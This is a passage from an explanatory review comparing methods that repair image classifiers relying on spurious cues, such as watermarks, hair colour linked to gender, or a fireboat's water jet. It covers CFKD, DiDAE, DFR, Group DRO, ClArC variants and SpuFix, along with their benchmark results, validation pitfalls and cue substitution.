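Across nine tests, including three further versions with only one rare group, CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six but the best worst-group accuracy in only four. In the first tissue test, its worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC, so a hospital that cared most about patients in the worst-served group would prefer RR-ClArC there.

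DFR did poorly on most of the small collections because it had only 32 images to learn from. The classifier had usually memorised them already, so retraining had no errors to correct and changed very little. On the follicle collection, DFR had 372 images and came within 1.2 points of CFKD. That gap is too small to mean much, because the test set has about 150 images and only about 12 of them show small follicles at the later stage. One more correct answer in that group would raise the average by about two points.

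CFKD failed on the tissue images with one rare group. Its average score stayed at 75.4%, and its score on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason by looking at the edited images. The images seemed plausible, but only a pathologist could judge whether an edit had changed the cancer.

This was not an independent test of CFKD. Bender is one of the method's inventors, both authors worked on the 2025 paper, and the CFKD scores in the two papers are identical on all five collections they share. Some of the other scores changed. DFR's score rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on follicles and fell from 77.5% to 73.1% on blond hair. Differences of a few points between methods may therefore depend on how researchers set up the methods.

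CFKD was also the slowest method. At the speed reported for SCE on the squares, making four edits of each of 1,000 images would take more than two days on one graphics processor. Group DRO runs took two hours at most, and P-ClArC runs usually took a minute or two.

### Choosing a repair with two validation images

Most repairs have settings to choose, such as which layer to search for the cue. Developers normally try many settings and keep the classifier that does best on validation images. If a rare group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points.

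Trying many settings then makes a lucky result likely. A classifier that gets only 40% of rare images right has a 0.4⁴ chance, or about 2.6%, of getting all four rare validation images right. If the results of 100 such classifiers were independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right would be over 90%. The developer might choose that classifier even though it still relies on the spurious cue.

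Delzer and Bender found this problem in practice. For one version of the blond-hair task, P-ClArC did best on validation images when it removed the cue near the start of the network, but best on test images when it removed the cue in the middle. RR-ClArC was affected most because it has more settings and small changes to them can have large effects. Group DRO and DFR have few settings, so a lucky choice was less likely.

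The problem gets worse if nobody knows the groups. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them with the program that clusters heatmaps. It gave usable labels for five of the nine collections and never managed to separate faces by gender. On the smile images with two rare groups, only 20% of the images it placed in one of those groups belonged there. With its labels, RR-ClArC's average on that task fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Another setting would have repaired the classifier almost as well as before, but the researchers chose a worse one because validation images were mislabelled.

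CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead of group labels. This is the share of edits to validation photographs that the teacher accepts as real changes to the object. The score is high if, for example, most edits towards "not blond" now darken the hair. It can use many new pictures instead of two rare photographs, but its reliability is limited by the teacher and the generator. In this study, an unbiased model again supplied the judgments.

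### Retraining on DiDAE's edits

DiDAE's speed removes much of CFKD's cost. The following results use Gain except where they give accuracies.

On the squares, Bender and colleagues labelled DiDAE's directions themselves and reached a Gain of 80.1. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both reached 56.2, Group DRO 20.8 and DFR 2.0. This result does not depend on an unbiased teacher, though DiDAE again benefited from its specially trained encoder. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards, where the surroundings were the spurious cue, DiDAE reached 16.3, RR-ClArC 10.7 and Group DRO 5.4. DFR had no effect, and P-ClArC made the classifier slightly worse.

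In their January version, Bender and Morik compared DiDAE with group-label methods on blond hair. Retraining on DiDAE's edits gave an average group accuracy of 78.3%, against 77.5% for DFR and 73.0% to 74.5% for the other methods. The 0.8-point lead over DFR is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between DFR's scores in the two other papers. The October version of DiDAE did better, with a Gain of 35.5, which would mean an accuracy of about 82% from a starting accuracy of 72.7%. However, the October study did not rerun the group-label methods on faces.

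On tissue, DiDAE's Gain of 35.0 can't be compared with DFR or Group DRO, because both need images from the rare groups and the training data contained none. RR-ClArC's 81.3% in the earlier table corresponds to a Gain of 58, but this isn't comparable to DiDAE's result because RR-ClArC had a few rare-group images to learn from.

The freight-car repair is the most realistic test because nobody had planted the cue. DiDAE ranked the view down a railway track among the classifier's cues, and the paper's first author marked it as spurious. One round of CFKD then raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, closing about a fifth of the gap to 100%. However, the classifier had got only one of the 28 freight cars with tracks wrong, and correcting that one alone would raise the average by about 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement. The repair did no visible harm, but the test is too small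 to show that it helped.

The planted water jet gave a clearer result. Average group accuracy for fireboats and lifeboats rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was on images without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, as expected if the classifier had stopped relying on the jet. Accuracy on images with a jet also rose, from 98.8% to 99.3%.

### Recombined pictures and repairs without retraining

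CFKD waits for the classifier to reveal a fault. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, instead break up common correlations in advance. They use separate generators for an object's shape, its texture and its background, and combine the results as

*image* = *mask* × *textured object* + (1 − *mask*) × *background*,

where the mask is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it. Each part can come from a different class, so a picture might have the shape of a teapot, the fur of a tiger and a beach behind it. The classifier learns to name each part separately, which discourages it from using a beach as evidence for the shape.

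This method needs no teacher and no list of suspected cues. But it separates only the three factors that the researchers chose, so it offers no obvious help with a watermark or a hospital's marker. The recombined pictures also look less natural than photographs. On ImageNet, training with the recombined pictures made the classifier rely more on shape but lowered its ordinary accuracy from about 76% to about 74%.

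SpuFix, which Neuhaus and colleagues introduced together with their catalogue of ImageNet cues, requires no retraining. It uses the split of a class score into contributions *α*ₗ from separate components. For every component that a person has marked as spurious, it subtracts the contribution whenever that is positive:

*repaired score* = *score* − Σ max(*α*ₗ, 0).

In the earlier example, a fountain scored 11 for "fireboat", with 5 of those points coming from its jet. SpuFix removes those 5 points, so a score of 9 for "fountain" would now win. A real fireboat with a jet also loses 5 points, but keeps the points from the boat itself. The method can find matching components in other ImageNet classifiers, and reduces their ordinary accuracy only slightly. It reduces their reliance on the catalogued cues without eliminating it, and does not address cues missing from the catalogue.

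Removing a cue from an encoder's representation can leave traces of it elsewhere in the network. Bender and colleagues tested a related repair that removes the cue's direction from the representation and then retrains a simple linear classifier. Its Gain was 53.4 on the squares and 22.6 on faces, while CFKD reached 84.7 and 70.6 with the same kind of classifier. The researchers suggest this gap arises because the encoder stores the same information in several directions. An edited picture changes all of them together, so the classifier can learn to ignore the cue wherever it appears.

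A good repair can lower ordinary accuracy. The tint-reading classifier in the opening example scored 98% on its skewed test set. If a repaired version gets 90% right in every group, its score on that test set falls to 90%, but its average group accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Delzer and Bender report only group accuracies for their repaired classifiers, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, they lost on the original mix of images. Their plots for the squares show that Group DRO gained accuracy in the rare groups partly by making mistakes in the large ones, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC did not.

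### Whether another cue takes over

A classifier that can no longer use gender to predict hair colour might turn to make-up or the background instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of substitution in tests on pictures of cars with two planted cues, the background and an accompanying object. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other, though CFKD was not among the methods tested.

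Delzer and Bender could not settle the question for CFKD because they had labels for only one confounder in each collection. Their data contained other possible confounders: the clustering program sometimes grouped faces by background colour, and it grouped some tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. If a repaired classifier had switched to a cue like the black bar, its accuracy should have dropped on test images where that cue didn't predict the label. If the cue also predicted the label in the test images, the switch could have gone unnoticed.

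CFKD can in principle catch a substitute cue by editing pictures again after each round. In a few selected pictures that Bender and colleagues show, the edits first changed the watermark, make-up or follicle size, and later changed the mouth, hair or cells. Delzer and Bender ran only one round. Catching a new cue also requires a generator that can draw it and a teacher who recognises that the object has stayed the same.
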